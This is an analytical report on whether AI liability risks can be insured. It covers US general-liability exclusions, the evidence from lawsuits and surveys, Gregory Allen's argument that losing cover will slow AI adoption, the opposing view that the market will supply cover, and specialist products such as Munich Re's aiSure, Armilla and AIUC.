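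Jia and colleagues see a hint of adverse selection in their survey, where firms that used generative AI often, or had already suffered a severe failure, wanted insurance more. This is weak evidence, because selection hurts an insurer only when it cannot detect differences in risk between customers or cannot charge for them, and an insurer can ask about both AI use and past failures on an application form.

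Information asymmetry also causes moral hazard, where customers take less care because they are insured. If having staff check a chatbot's answers costs $30,000 a year and prevents $40,000 of losses, an uninsured firm should pay for the checks. A fully insured firm would save $30,000 by dropping them if its insurer didn't notice. Insurers usually respond with deductibles and conditions. For AI, Jia and colleagues suggest model audits, outside certification, reporting duties and restrictions on use. Somebody has to verify each of these, and a customer can change its system soon after an audit.

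Underwriters admit that they have little data on AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, surveyed 144 market participants and concluded, according to CSIS, that their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Insurers could not always tell whether a customer used AI in the ordinary course of business, and they collected little data on it when selling a policy. CSIS also reports that 86 percent of Lloyd's underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years.

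The survey shows that insurers lack the information, but they may be able to get it. They could ask for more data on AI when they sell a policy. CSIS reports that the insurer Beazley now requires answers to structured questions about AI governance. A questionnaire will identify firms without rules for using AI, though it may miss those that ignore their own rules.

Trout and colleagues think that many underwriters are also too optimistic. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed that their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. But the surveys asked about different things, and a firm that uses AI only to draft letters can manage its AI risk adequately without a model for governing agents.

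Some of what insurers call asymmetry is ignorance that both sides share. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, summarizing a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, points out that a deployer that buys access to a model usually knows little about how the developer trained it. CSIS nevertheless includes the training data among the things that a customer knows better than its insurer. A firm that doesn't know its model is unusually risky has no special reason to buy insurance, so shared ignorance makes the price uncertain but does not cause adverse selection. An insurer can deal with uncertainty by charging more, whereas under adverse selection a higher price drives away the customers it most wants to keep.

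### AI cover that nobody priced

Carrier Management reported in February 2026 that a study by Lockton Re (2026), the reinsurance business of the broker Lockton, working with Armilla, found that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks". *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) describes Armilla as an agency that sells only AI insurance. Armilla therefore benefits if customers stop relying on their general policies, but the study's finding matches what the Lloyd's underwriters said about themselves.

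CGL customers can still pay for AI cover that insurers have not priced separately. Insurers generally base CGL premiums on the type of business and its sales or payroll, without pricing each tool it uses. If AI caused more injuries on building sites, contractors' premiums would rise in later years even if no one had identified AI as the cause. The insurer would lose money in the meantime, and contractors that never used AI would pay the same increase as those that did.

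No one knows how much of this unpriced exposure exists. Trout and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, a figure they took from another source. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* broadens the figure to artificial intelligence in general and notes that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were co-authors. Trout's report has 37 authors, of whom one lists an affiliation with Anthropic, one with OpenAI and four with AIUC. According to its authorship note, only Cristian Trout of AIUC necessarily endorses every claim.

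AIUC also has a commercial interest in the number. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry question the report's warnings for that reason. A share above 90 percent is still plausible, since most policies do not mention AI and the market for policies that explicitly cover it is small. But the share would be just as high if agents caused almost no losses. Trout and colleagues say that many portfolio managers probably don't know how exposed they are, and an insurer cannot calculate a premium from a share of an unknown total.

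Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that strike many policyholders at once, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Their exclusion would be much narrower than CG 40 47, which also removes cover when a single firm's chatbot gives one customer dangerous advice.

### From CAD 812 to $1.5 billion

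CSIS supports its point about average losses with four cases, all of which it attributes to an AI system confidently generating false content. The amounts were CAD 812 for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, $110 million in a claim against Google, and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. CSIS argues that any premium is a guess when losses are spread over six orders of magnitude.

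Only two of the four cases fit the description. Air Canada's chatbot stated a rule that did not exist. The solar installer Wolf River Electric similarly alleges that Google's AI Overviews feature published false claims about its business practices. Wolf River is demanding at least $110 million, but Google has not paid it.

Criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior Arup executives and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer the money. The loss came from fraud, not from an error by an AI system, and insurers would look first to crime or cyber policies. Anthropic's settlement resolved claims that it had infringed copyright in books, and it would have faced those claims even if its models had never produced a false statement.

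The list therefore contains one actual loss from false content, of CAD 812, and one undecided claim, which is not enough to establish the range of losses from a single cause. The list does show that AI is too broad a category to price as one risk. An insurer could estimate losses from chatbot errors, deepfake fraud and copyright claims separately, much as property insurers do with fire and theft.

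A wide range of losses is also normal in liability insurance, where a fall in a shop may cause a bruise or permanent paralysis, but policy limits make the range manageable. If Wolf River's claim had been against a firm with a $1 million policy, the insurer would have owed at most $1 million plus legal defense costs, which CGL insurers usually pay on top of the limit. Limits protect an insurer much less when thousands of customers claim over the same faulty model. Maximum possible loss is therefore the more serious obstacle of the two red criteria that concern the size of losses.

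### Lawsuits and paid claims

With few claims to study, insurers and their advisers count lawsuits instead. The most quoted count comes from Testudo, which has sold liability cover for generative AI since January 2026 and, according to S&P Global, scans US litigation data. Using Testudo's data, CSIS reports that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and 137 percent in the last year of that period. Captive.com's *Gallagher Re*, an article on the broker's research, counts more than 700 lawsuits between 2020 and 2025, but applies the 978 percent growth to filings rather than the cumulative total.

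The wording matters because a cumulative total can only go up. A steady 100 lawsuits a year would raise the total from 100 to 500 in four years, an increase of 400 percent with no change in the rate. If Testudo's total rose 978 percent to about 700, it started from only about 65. The 137 percent increase is more informative, because filings were accelerating whether it refers to the running total or to yearly filings. If it refers to the running total, plaintiffs filed more than half of all the lawsuits in 2025. If it refers to yearly filings, they more than doubled.

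Wolfe Research, also cited by CSIS, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140 percent. That is more than Testudo's reported total for its whole period, so the two must be counting different things. Wolfe probably includes all kinds of AI, while Testudo counts only generative AI. CSIS also cites the Stanford AI Index's count of 362 AI-related incidents for 2025, up 55 percent, but an incident may not lead to a lawsuit or an insured loss.

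To turn any of these figures into a frequency, an insurer would need to know how many firms were using AI and how heavily. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025. If lawsuits grew by about 140 percent, there were fewer of them per dollar spent than the year before. The comparison is crude because lawsuits lag behind use, but it shows that lawsuits can rise steeply without AI becoming riskier to insure.

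Many of the lawsuits would not involve a deployer's general liability insurer. The copyright suits against OpenAI, for example, are against a developer, so they don't involve a contractor's general liability policy.

There is much less evidence on paid claims, and it suggests that there have been few. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) describes a February survey report which predicted that the market would not broadly change its wording without a significant surge in AI claims or litigation. This implies that no such surge was apparent by then. In Gallagher's research, four in five insurance professionals did not report any AI-linked losses among their customers.

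The small number of known payments is hard to interpret because liability claims can take years to settle. A customer hurt in 2025 may sue in 2026 and receive a settlement in 2028. If there are few payments by late 2026, the risk may be small, or it may be large with lawsuits still in progress. Insurers with a duty to defend start paying lawyers long before a settlement, so the rise in lawsuits already costs them money, even if courts later reject most of the claims.

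## The case that losing cover will slow AI adoption

Gregory Allen accepts that insurers have good reasons to avoid a risk they cannot price. In the CSIS paper he objects to the combined result of their decisions, which he thinks will slow the spread of AI through American business and could, in the worst case, have nearly the effect of strict government regulation. His argument runs as follows:

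1. Businesses need insurance in order to trade. Customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant cover, so for many firms an activity that nobody will insure is close to a prohibited one.
2. This need has long allowed insurers to set safety rules, because they can refuse to cover a business that ignores them.
3. With AI, insurers are withdrawing cover without offering a standard that a business could meet to get it back.
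4. Insurers are therefore regulating AI by private decision. State insurance departments approve the wording, but no legislature has chosen the outcome.

Allen concludes that adoption "will undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude AI at the next round of renewals.

The nonprofit Fathom paid for Allen's paper and developed the idea behind one of the paper's four proposals, which is to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI systems. Allen discloses both facts. He calls information asymmetry the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, and this is the problem IVOs are meant to reduce. One of his main sources, the AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues, also has a co-author from Fathom. Allen may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell or promote.

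### The Iranian tankers

Allen opens with an example from 2012, when the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to deny protection and indemnity insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude. This insurance pays for spills, collisions and injuries, and nearly all major oil ports turn away ships that lack it. Tankers stopped loading Iranian oil because they could not unload it, and Iran's exports fell sharply without a naval blockade.

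The sanctions worked because ports demanded insurance. No general law requires an American business to insure its use of AI. A firm whose insurer attaches CG 40 47, ISO's broadest AI exclusion, still has a general liability policy and can show customers a certificate of insurance, which normally lists policies and limits but not every exclusion. The firm is like a tanker whose policy excludes one kind of spill. The ship can still dock, but its owner will have to pay for that kind of spill.

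Insurance was also only part of the pressure on Iran, because the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil in the same year. Allen's more recent example is the Strait of Hormuz, where insurers withdrew war-risk cover on 5 March 2026. He says this made the passage too risky for shipowners, but missiles, drones and mines would have kept many ships away anyway.

An AI exclusion could stop a business from using AI, but only if a customer, lender or regulator insisted on AI cover, as the ports in the tanker case insisted on cover for spills.

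### Insurers as rule-makers

Allen's best historical example is fire safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, but nearly all states and cities do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set premiums accordingly. Trout and colleagues add Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers helped found in 1894 to test and certify electrical equipment. Its mark became a condition of insurance and was later written into law.

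Insurers have not always done this well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a long dispute among scholars. Some point to insurers that audit customers and pay for safety research, while others point to insurers that underprice risks to win market share or encourage customers to hide information.

In several of the successes, the law required people to buy the insurance. Massachusetts required drivers to hold liability insurance from 1927, and almost every other state followed. Trout and colleagues report that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers buy workers' compensation insurance. An employer could not avoid its insurer's safety rules by going without cover, whereas a business can accept an AI exclusion and keep using AI. Insurers therefore have less power to regulate AI than they had to regulate factories, which reduces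 both the harm exclusions can do and the good that conditions on cover could do.

The claim that insurers are withdrawing without offering a standard is truer of ordinary policy forms than of the whole market. Allen himself describes specialists that evaluate AI systems and then insure them, though only up to limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and concludes that the market is not simply expanding or contracting. Small firms have fewer choices. Rosanes reports that admitted insurers offer no product to replace the cover contractors lose.

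### What vendors' contracts leave to the customer

If a deployer cannot claim on its insurance, standard contracts make it difficult to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI model. According to CSIS, OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to the amount the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. The contracts typically include no promise about how well the model will perform.

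Suppose a chain of garden stores pays $24,000 a year for the model behind its chatbot. The chatbot tells a customer to mix two chemicals that should never be mixed, and a court orders the chain to pay $3 million for the injury. The chain can recover at most $24,000 from the developer. An ordinary CGL policy with a $5 million limit would pay the claim. With CG 40 47 attached, the chain would have to pay at least $2,976,000 itself.

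Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google (for Vertex AI) promise to indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. These promises do not cover injury, defamation, discrimination, fraud, regulatory penalties or harm done by an autonomous agent. They could replace some of the cover that CG 40 47 removes for copyright claims over advertisements, but none of the cover it removes for injury and property damage.

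Allen thinks the developers' position is defensible, because companies that cannot price their own exposure can hardly take on their customers' as well. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million and faces claims in the billions. Even large customers have little power to negotiate, because only a few companies supply the most capable models.

The caps bind only the customer that signed the contract, so an injured person may still be able to sue the developer directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over automated hiring, the defendant sells the screening software that other employers use. Allen cites the case as one where the deployer became the defendant, but it is better evidence that a vendor can be sued.

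Whether an uninsured risk deters a firm depends largely on the firm's size. Suppose the garden chain's chatbot earns $100,000 a year and has a 1 in 150 chance each year of causing a $3 million claim. The expected cost of claims is $20,000 a year, so the chatbot is worth having on average. A company with $500 million in assets could run it uninsured. A family firm worth $2 million would face about a 6.5 percent chance of ruin over ten years, and might sensibly switch it off. A start-up with almost no assets might carry on, because bankruptcy would limit its loss and the injured customer would go unpaid. The exclusions should therefore slow adoption most among established small and mid-sized firms. PYMNTS cites a law firm that also considers small and mid-sized businesses the most exposed, because they often have no specialized cover.

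### China and the European Union

Allen contrasts the American exclusions with China, where four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on "sci-tech insurance" on 2 March 2026. The priority sectors include AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialized insurance, with pilots around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. The state-controlled insurer PICC has already tried selling cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property or harmed someone by misusing their likeness or damaging their reputation.

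The comparison shows that the two governments have different policies, but not that China's policy has increased the use of AI. Allen reports that premiums for technology insurance in China rose about 44 percent in 2025, against 7.4 percent for the insurance industry as a whole. That growth came before the guidelines, and premiums do not measure how many firms adopted AI. He also writes that Chinese firms, unlike American ones, face "no such squeeze", but he does not compare what ordinary liability policies exclude in the two countries.

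Allen uses Europe to answer a different objection, that American insurers are filling a gap left by light regulation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI get compensation, but formally withdrew it in July 2025. The EU also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It extended its product liability rules to software and AI in 2024, but Allen expects few successful claims under them this decade. In his view, vendor contracts and differing national laws now determine who pays for AI harm in Europe as well.

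This fairly answers anyone who thinks a large AI statute would have settled the matter. But the point is about liability law, and Allen gives no evidence that European insurers are withdrawing cover or that European firms are using less AI as a result.

### Business use of AI since the exclusions began

The best US data come from a Census Bureau survey that represents nearly all businesses with employees. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI grew between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, staying within a range of 17 to 20 percent. Between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Insurers could use ISO's exclusions from 1 January 2026, so adoption kept rising during the first four months they were available.

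This survey can't show whether adoption rose more slowly than before. Jeffrey Allen (2026) found in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the adoption rate grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025. In November, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. The change came about six weeks before the exclusions took effect, so growth before and after them can't be compared directly.

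Other surveys report much higher use. *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that 88 percent of organizations used AI in 2025, up ten points in a year. Gallagher found that 63 percent of businesses had put AI into operation in at least part of their work, up from 45 percent in 2025. Much of the gap is probably due to which firms answered. The Census survey includes the very small firms that make up most American businesses, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that larger firms were more likely to use AI. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent.

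None of these surveys tests Gregory Allen's prediction directly. Most policies probably had no AI exclusion during the period, and adoption might have risen faster without the exclusions that did exist. The Census measure also counts a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that lets AI agents run its warehouse. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Production and distribution were among the least common uses. If exclusions stopped firms from using AI where it could injure people, the overall adoption rate would hardly change.

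### The reasons firms give for holding back

Surveys of firms that do not use AI seldom mention insurance. The Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why they had no plans to. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith 2026) reports the main answers from North Carolina, where adoption rates closely match the national ones. About 63 percent said AI did not apply to their business. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, at 22 percent each, while 13 percent thought the technology was not mature enough and 7 percent found it too expensive.

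Firms elsewhere give similar answers. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common barriers were having no identified need for AI and lacking the skills to use it. In the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers, shortages of talent and poor data were each a major hurdle for about a third of firms. This result counts against Allen more than the others do, because insurance buyers should be the first to notice if a lack of cover is slowing their company's adoption of AI.

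A survey can miss insurance as a barrier if it doesn't list it as a possible answer, and some firms may describe the same worry in other words. In 2025, 53.61 percent of EU firms that had considered AI and decided against it cited uncertainty about the legal consequences, according to Eurostat figures published by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. That was slightly more than the year before, although more firms (70.31 percent) cited lack of expertise. A firm that doesn't know what it could be liable for might well go ahead if an insurer agreed to pay. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) also reports policy and regulatory limits among the barriers that small American firms described.

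In the survey result closest to Allen's argument, reported by Trout and colleagues, some 60 percent of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues link this to the Geneva Association's finding that over 90 percent of insurance buyers wanted cover tailored to generative AI, but the two figures come from different surveys. A manager may also slow a project because errors would annoy customers or waste staff time, and liability insurance would not help with either.

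Demand for cover does not show that firms will refuse to use AI without it. Carrier Management reports that about half of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey would pay 10 to 20 percent more for insurance that covered generative AI, and over 15 percent would pay more than that. But 71 percent had already started using generative AI, at a time when dedicated cover was still scarce.

*US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist* (Recamara, 2026) reports on another Gallagher survey, of 1,000 American business owners. In it, 89 percent were at least somewhat worried about AI's effect on their business, but these owners also planned to keep investing in AI, according to Gallagher. The survey also found that 94 percent feared their insurance might not cover some event or loss, though that question was not specific to AI.

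### Contracts and cancelled projects

If Allen is right about how exclusions will slow adoption, there should eventually be contracts that require suppliers to hold AI cover, and companies that gave up an AI project because they could not get it. His paper gives no example of either. He says that customers turn away uninsured suppliers, but he is referring to business insurance in general.

Contracts increasingly deal with AI. Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts*, a law firm's guide, describes clauses that require testing, monitoring, human oversight or compliance with AI laws, and others in which a supplier promises that it used no AI to make a product. These clauses govern the supplier's conduct whether or not it is insured. A promise to use no AI could slow adoption more directly than any insurance exclusion.

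It may also be too early for any cancellations to be known. Companies seldom announce the projects they drop, and many may not know that their cover has changed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, tells brokers that most of their clients have not checked. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports the same view from Erin Kenneally. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she gains from concern about the problem.

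If Kenneally is right, the exclusions cannot yet be slowing adoption much, because firms that think they are insured will behave as if they are. The first effect would be uninsured losses. Adoption might slow later, perhaps abruptly, if an insurer's well-publicized refusal to pay a claim led other firms to read their policies.

### Forecasts of the effect

Trout and colleagues include an estimate by AIUC that a gap in AI insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in GDP over a decade. AIUC started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would raise US GDP by up to 5.4 percent in ten years. It assumed that GDP would otherwise grow from $30 trillion to $36.57 trillion, which makes the forecast gain about $2 trillion. It then changed the country's score for AI preparedness and scaled the gain in proportion.

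The $200 billion is about a tenth of the total gain. It depends on how far AIUC moved the preparedness score and on attributing the difference to insurers. The figure is an estimate of how much would be lost if a lack of insurance slowed adoption. AIUC did not observe any firms deciding whether to use AI without cover, so the estimate cannot show that a lack of insurance does slow adoption.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms and had a language model, Qwen3-8B, decide for each one whether to use AI and whether to insure against losses from it. They ran the simulation three times with insurance available and three times without, for 300 simulated days each time. On average, 84.38 percent of firms were using AI at the end when insurance was available, compared with 74.97 percent when it was not. An average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt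 with insurance available, compared with 4.33 without.

The simulation supports the direction of Allen's argument, but the researchers designed the firms to be sensitive to losses, so insurance was likely to make a difference. They also held adverse selection and moral hazard constant, although these are among the main reasons real insurers hesitate. Even in this setting, about three-quarters of firms used AI without any insurance for it. The result suggests that losing cover would slow adoption but not stop it.

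### Terrorism cover after 2001

Insurers' withdrawal from terrorism risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a better test than the tankers, because private insurers made the decision and the economic damage was large. Trout and colleagues report that insurers raised property premiums and added many terrorism exclusions. Many bank loans required borrowers to hold insurance, which they suddenly could not do. As a result, according to the report, airlines stopped flying and major construction projects halted until the federal government intervened.

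The size of the effect is much less certain. The report puts the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. The remaining $94 billion, roughly, was mostly lost economic activity. But the report attributes most of the losses to consumer fear and gives no separate figure for the loss of insurance. Government support also arrived before anyone could observe the effects of years without terrorism cover.

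The terrorism exclusions had a strong effect because loans required terrorism cover, much as the tanker sanctions did because ports required insurance. AI exclusions could have a similar effect if banks or large customers began to require AI cover, and the damage would be worse if they did so before insurers offered it at a reasonable price. Without such requirements, each firm can decide for itself whether it can bear the risk. The shock should also be more gradual than in 2001, because AI exclusions take effect as each policy renews.

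In one respect, though, AI use is easier to deter than construction was. A firm whose bank objected to uninsured AI could satisfy the bank by switching off its chatbot. The owner of a half-built tower could not remove the risk of terrorism, and so had a strong reason to press for a solution.

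## The case that the market will supply AI cover on its own

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect insurers to fill the gap. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that several kinds of liability policy already cover AI losses without mentioning AI. They expect affirmative cover, which so far exists only in "tiny bits", to grow as cyber insurance did, and they advise courts to anticipate that growth. They also want lawyers and judges to consider AI liability one type of harm at a time, so that a decision about bodily injury need not decide copyright claims too.

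Their point about existing policies was stronger when they first made it in Sharkey and Abraham (2025), an earlier version of the essay dated 4 November, eight weeks before insurers could use ISO's exclusions. It probably still holds for most businesses, but not once a business's policy renews with CG 40 47 attached. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also reports that cyber and general liability policies cover many AI risks, and that insurers may struggle to apply exclusions where AI's involvement is hard to prove.

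Erin Kenneally is less optimistic about existing cover, finding in *Artificial Insurance* (2026) that even the most relevant cyber and technology liability products leave organizations exposed to significant harms specific to AI. Both views can be right, because cover for injuries does not include every other kind of loss.

Abraham and Sharkey's prediction about affirmative cover could come true even if ordinary policies stop covering AI losses. Exclusions may help the new market, since firms that know they have no cover have a reason to buy it. But an insurer that sells a separate AI policy also has a reason to remove AI from its ordinary ones, and Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) tells readers to expect exclusions alongside the new products. The market could therefore grow as predicted while businesses pay extra for protection that their standard policies used to include.

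### Why bodily injury is easier to insure

The insurers' argument that they lack data on both the frequency and the severity of AI claims is weaker for some harms than for others. A chemical burn costs about the same to treat whether a chatbot or a shop assistant gave the bad advice, and insurers have decades of records on such injuries, so they lack data only on how often AI advice will cause them. They have little data on either frequency or severity for cases where an AI search feature repeats a false accusation to millions of people.

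ISO already offers a form close to the division that Abraham and Sharkey recommend. CG 40 48, unlike CG 40 47, leaves cover for bodily injury and property damage in place, so it would suit an insurer that worries about AI defamation but believes it can price the risk of bodily injuries such as burns.

In a longer article, *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey apply the same approach to the law of liability. They argue that many legal tests don't require knowing how an AI system reached a particular output. This is a reply to scholars who think victims will rarely be able to prove fault because nobody can see how the system reached it. For example, a court could ask whether a garden-store chain acted reasonably in letting a chatbot give unchecked advice about chemicals, without knowing how the model produced it.

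They also reject a single rule for all AI. Depending on the use and the harm, they would apply negligence (liability for carelessness), product liability, strict liability or new legislation. This may suit each harm better than one rule, but insurers would have to wait for several sets of rulings in many states before they knew what they were covering.

### How the liability rule affects the cost of insurance

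Under strict liability, a business pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Many scholars of tort law favor this rule for companies that distribute AI commercially, because victims don't have to prove carelessness. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that these scholars have overlooked the rule's effect on the cost of insurance. Many victims already have health insurance. If a company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, customers pay for that coverage twice, through their health premiums and through the price of the product.

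Suppose an AI product has 100,000 users and injures ten of them a year, at a medical cost of $50,000 each. If no victim can prove negligence, health insurers pay the whole $500,000, or $5 per user. Now suppose strict liability makes the company more careful and prevents two of the ten injuries. The remaining eight cost each user $4 in health premiums and add $4 to the price of the product. Each user pays $8 instead of $5, not counting lawyers' fees. Users are better off only if avoiding two injuries is worth more to them than the extra $300,000.

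Geistfeld concludes only that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect. The duplication is smaller where a health insurer can reclaim its money from the victim's award. Few people insure themselves against defamation or discrimination, so there is also little duplication in those cases. His argument is therefore strongest for bodily injury.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether insurers will offer AI cover at a price businesses accept. If victims could prove negligence in only half of the cases where AI injured someone, strict liability would roughly double the number of valid claims, and premiums would have to rise to match. An insurer setting a price today has to guess which rule the courts will choose.

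### Allen's reply

In a paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen acknowledges that CFC, AIUC and the cyber insurer Coalition began selling affirmative AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without help from the US government. But he argues that the market will be too late and too small. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and AI cover that reached full scale in 2046 would not help firms deploying AI in 2027. He thinks better incident data and verification could help the market mature years, perhaps decades, sooner.

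This reply leaves the two sides closer than they first appear, since both expect the market to grow. It also sets a high standard for usefulness. A firm deciding whether to run a chatbot in 2027 can do without a mature market if it finds one policy that fits its business and costs less than the chatbot earns.

Allen contrasts the highest limits on sale, $25 million to $50 million per customer, with lawsuits that run into the billions. Lawsuits that large are mostly a problem for developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. A $25 million limit would be more than enough for the garden chain facing a $3 million injury claim. For most small and mid-sized deployers, the obstacles are more likely to be price, conditions and whether an insurer will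 accept them.

### The main products

Much of this market consists of managing general agents, companies that design and sell policies while insurers bear most or all of the risk. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all work this way. The table combines details from CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Alex Leung and colleagues.

| Product | What triggers payment | Who can buy it | Limit per customer | Who bears the risk |
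|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | Firms with a defined AI system that Munich Re can evaluate | Varies, with a cap on each guarantee | Munich Re, with Mosaic |
| Armilla | Model errors, hallucinations, agent failures, regulatory violations | Firms that use or sell AI | $25 million | Chaucer and Axis Capital, through Lloyd's |
| AIUC | Agent failures, including hallucinations, data leaks and copyright infringement | Firms whose agents pass AIUC's certification | $50 million | Insurers at Lloyd's or in similar syndicates |
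| Testudo | A lawsuit over generative AI | Mid-sized and large deployers | Not reported | Insurers at Lloyd's |
| CFC's added wording | The usual trigger of the policy it amends | Buyers of the amended policies | Depends on the policy | Insurers at Lloyd's |
| AXA XL's endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Cyber customers with their own generative AI models | Depends on the policy | AXA XL |

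Neither CSIS nor Leung and colleagues report a premium for any of these products. This is a serious gap in the evidence for both sides, because a policy with a $50 million limit does little to encourage adoption if it costs more than the AI saves.

AXA XL's endorsement, introduced in October 2024, covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models. It does not cover firms that use an outside service such as ChatGPT, though they probably need it most. The garden chain buys its model from a developer, so it would not qualify. Allen explains that an insurer can check the training data and testing when the customer controls the model, but not when the customer has no access to them either.

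He goes further and writes that most of the specialist market does not cover users of other companies' models. That looks too strong, because he describes such a restriction only for AXA XL's product, and Testudo sells specifically to businesses that deploy generative AI.

AIUC deals with the information problem by requiring certification. Customers must meet AIUC-1, its standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. Frequent tests make it harder for a customer to pass an audit and then switch to a riskier system. The tests also take time and money. A company that sells AI, such as the policyholder ElevenLabs, can justify this more easily than a family firm with one chatbot, because it can use the certificate to reassure its own customers.

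Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it pays for lawsuits that arrive while the policy is in force. An ordinary CGL policy usually pays for injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the lawsuit comes. If a chatbot's advice harmed someone in 2026 and the victim sued in 2028, the firm's 2026 CGL policy would normally pay. A firm with claims-made cover would be covered only if it had kept renewing the policy until 2028. Claims-made cover suits insurers because they can raise the price or leave the market as soon as losses mount. That may make them readier to sell cover now, but customers bear the risk that insurers will leave.

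CFC's approach requires the least of the buyer, because the AI wording is part of a policy the business already needs. CFC changed seven product lines in June 2026. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that it had also added AI cover to its intellectual property policy by September. Intelligent Insurer's *Silent cyber whispers cautionary historic tale to AI risk* quotes an executive, Davey, who expects AI cover in general to develop this way, through "adapted or enhanced versions of existing products" rather than as a separate line. If so, counting standalone AI policies will understate how much cover the market supplies.

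### A payout under a performance guarantee

Munich Re's aiSure has been on sale since 2018, longer than any other product in the table. Leung and colleagues describe a structure in which an AI supplier guarantees its system's performance to customers and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Developers' standard contracts rarely include such a guarantee.

Suppose a software company sells a mortgage lender a tool that screens applications. The company guarantees that the tool will get no more than 2 percent of them wrong, and promises to pay the lender $200 for each error above that level. Munich Re backs the guarantee up to $500,000. (These terms are invented.) The lender screens 50,000 applications in a year, so the guarantee allows 1,000 errors.

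- If the tool gets 1.9 percent wrong, it makes 950 errors and Munich Re pays nothing.
- If the rate is 3.5 percent, the tool makes 1,750 errors, which is 750 too many. The lender receives $150,000.
- If the rate is 10 percent, the tool makes 4,000 errors too many. The formula gives $800,000, but Munich Re pays only $500,000.

The lender does not have to sue anyone or prove carelessness. Munich Re charges according to how much customers use the tool and receives regular performance reports, so it can notice a growing problem early. The limit on each guarantee also caps Munich Re's loss if the tool fails for many lenders at once.

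But this cover can't replace what a business loses under CG 40 47. Suppose the tool's error rate stays at 1.9 percent, and one of its 950 errors leads to a discrimination suit that costs the lender $2 million. The guarantee pays nothing, because the tool performed as promised. A chatbot that answers 99.9 percent of questions correctly could likewise meet its target and still give an answer that injures someone.

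A performance trigger also requires somebody to count the errors. A lender using a mortgage tool can compare a sample of its decisions with those of experienced staff. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents may appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results, which makes their errors harder to count.

### The map of 55 threats and 26 products

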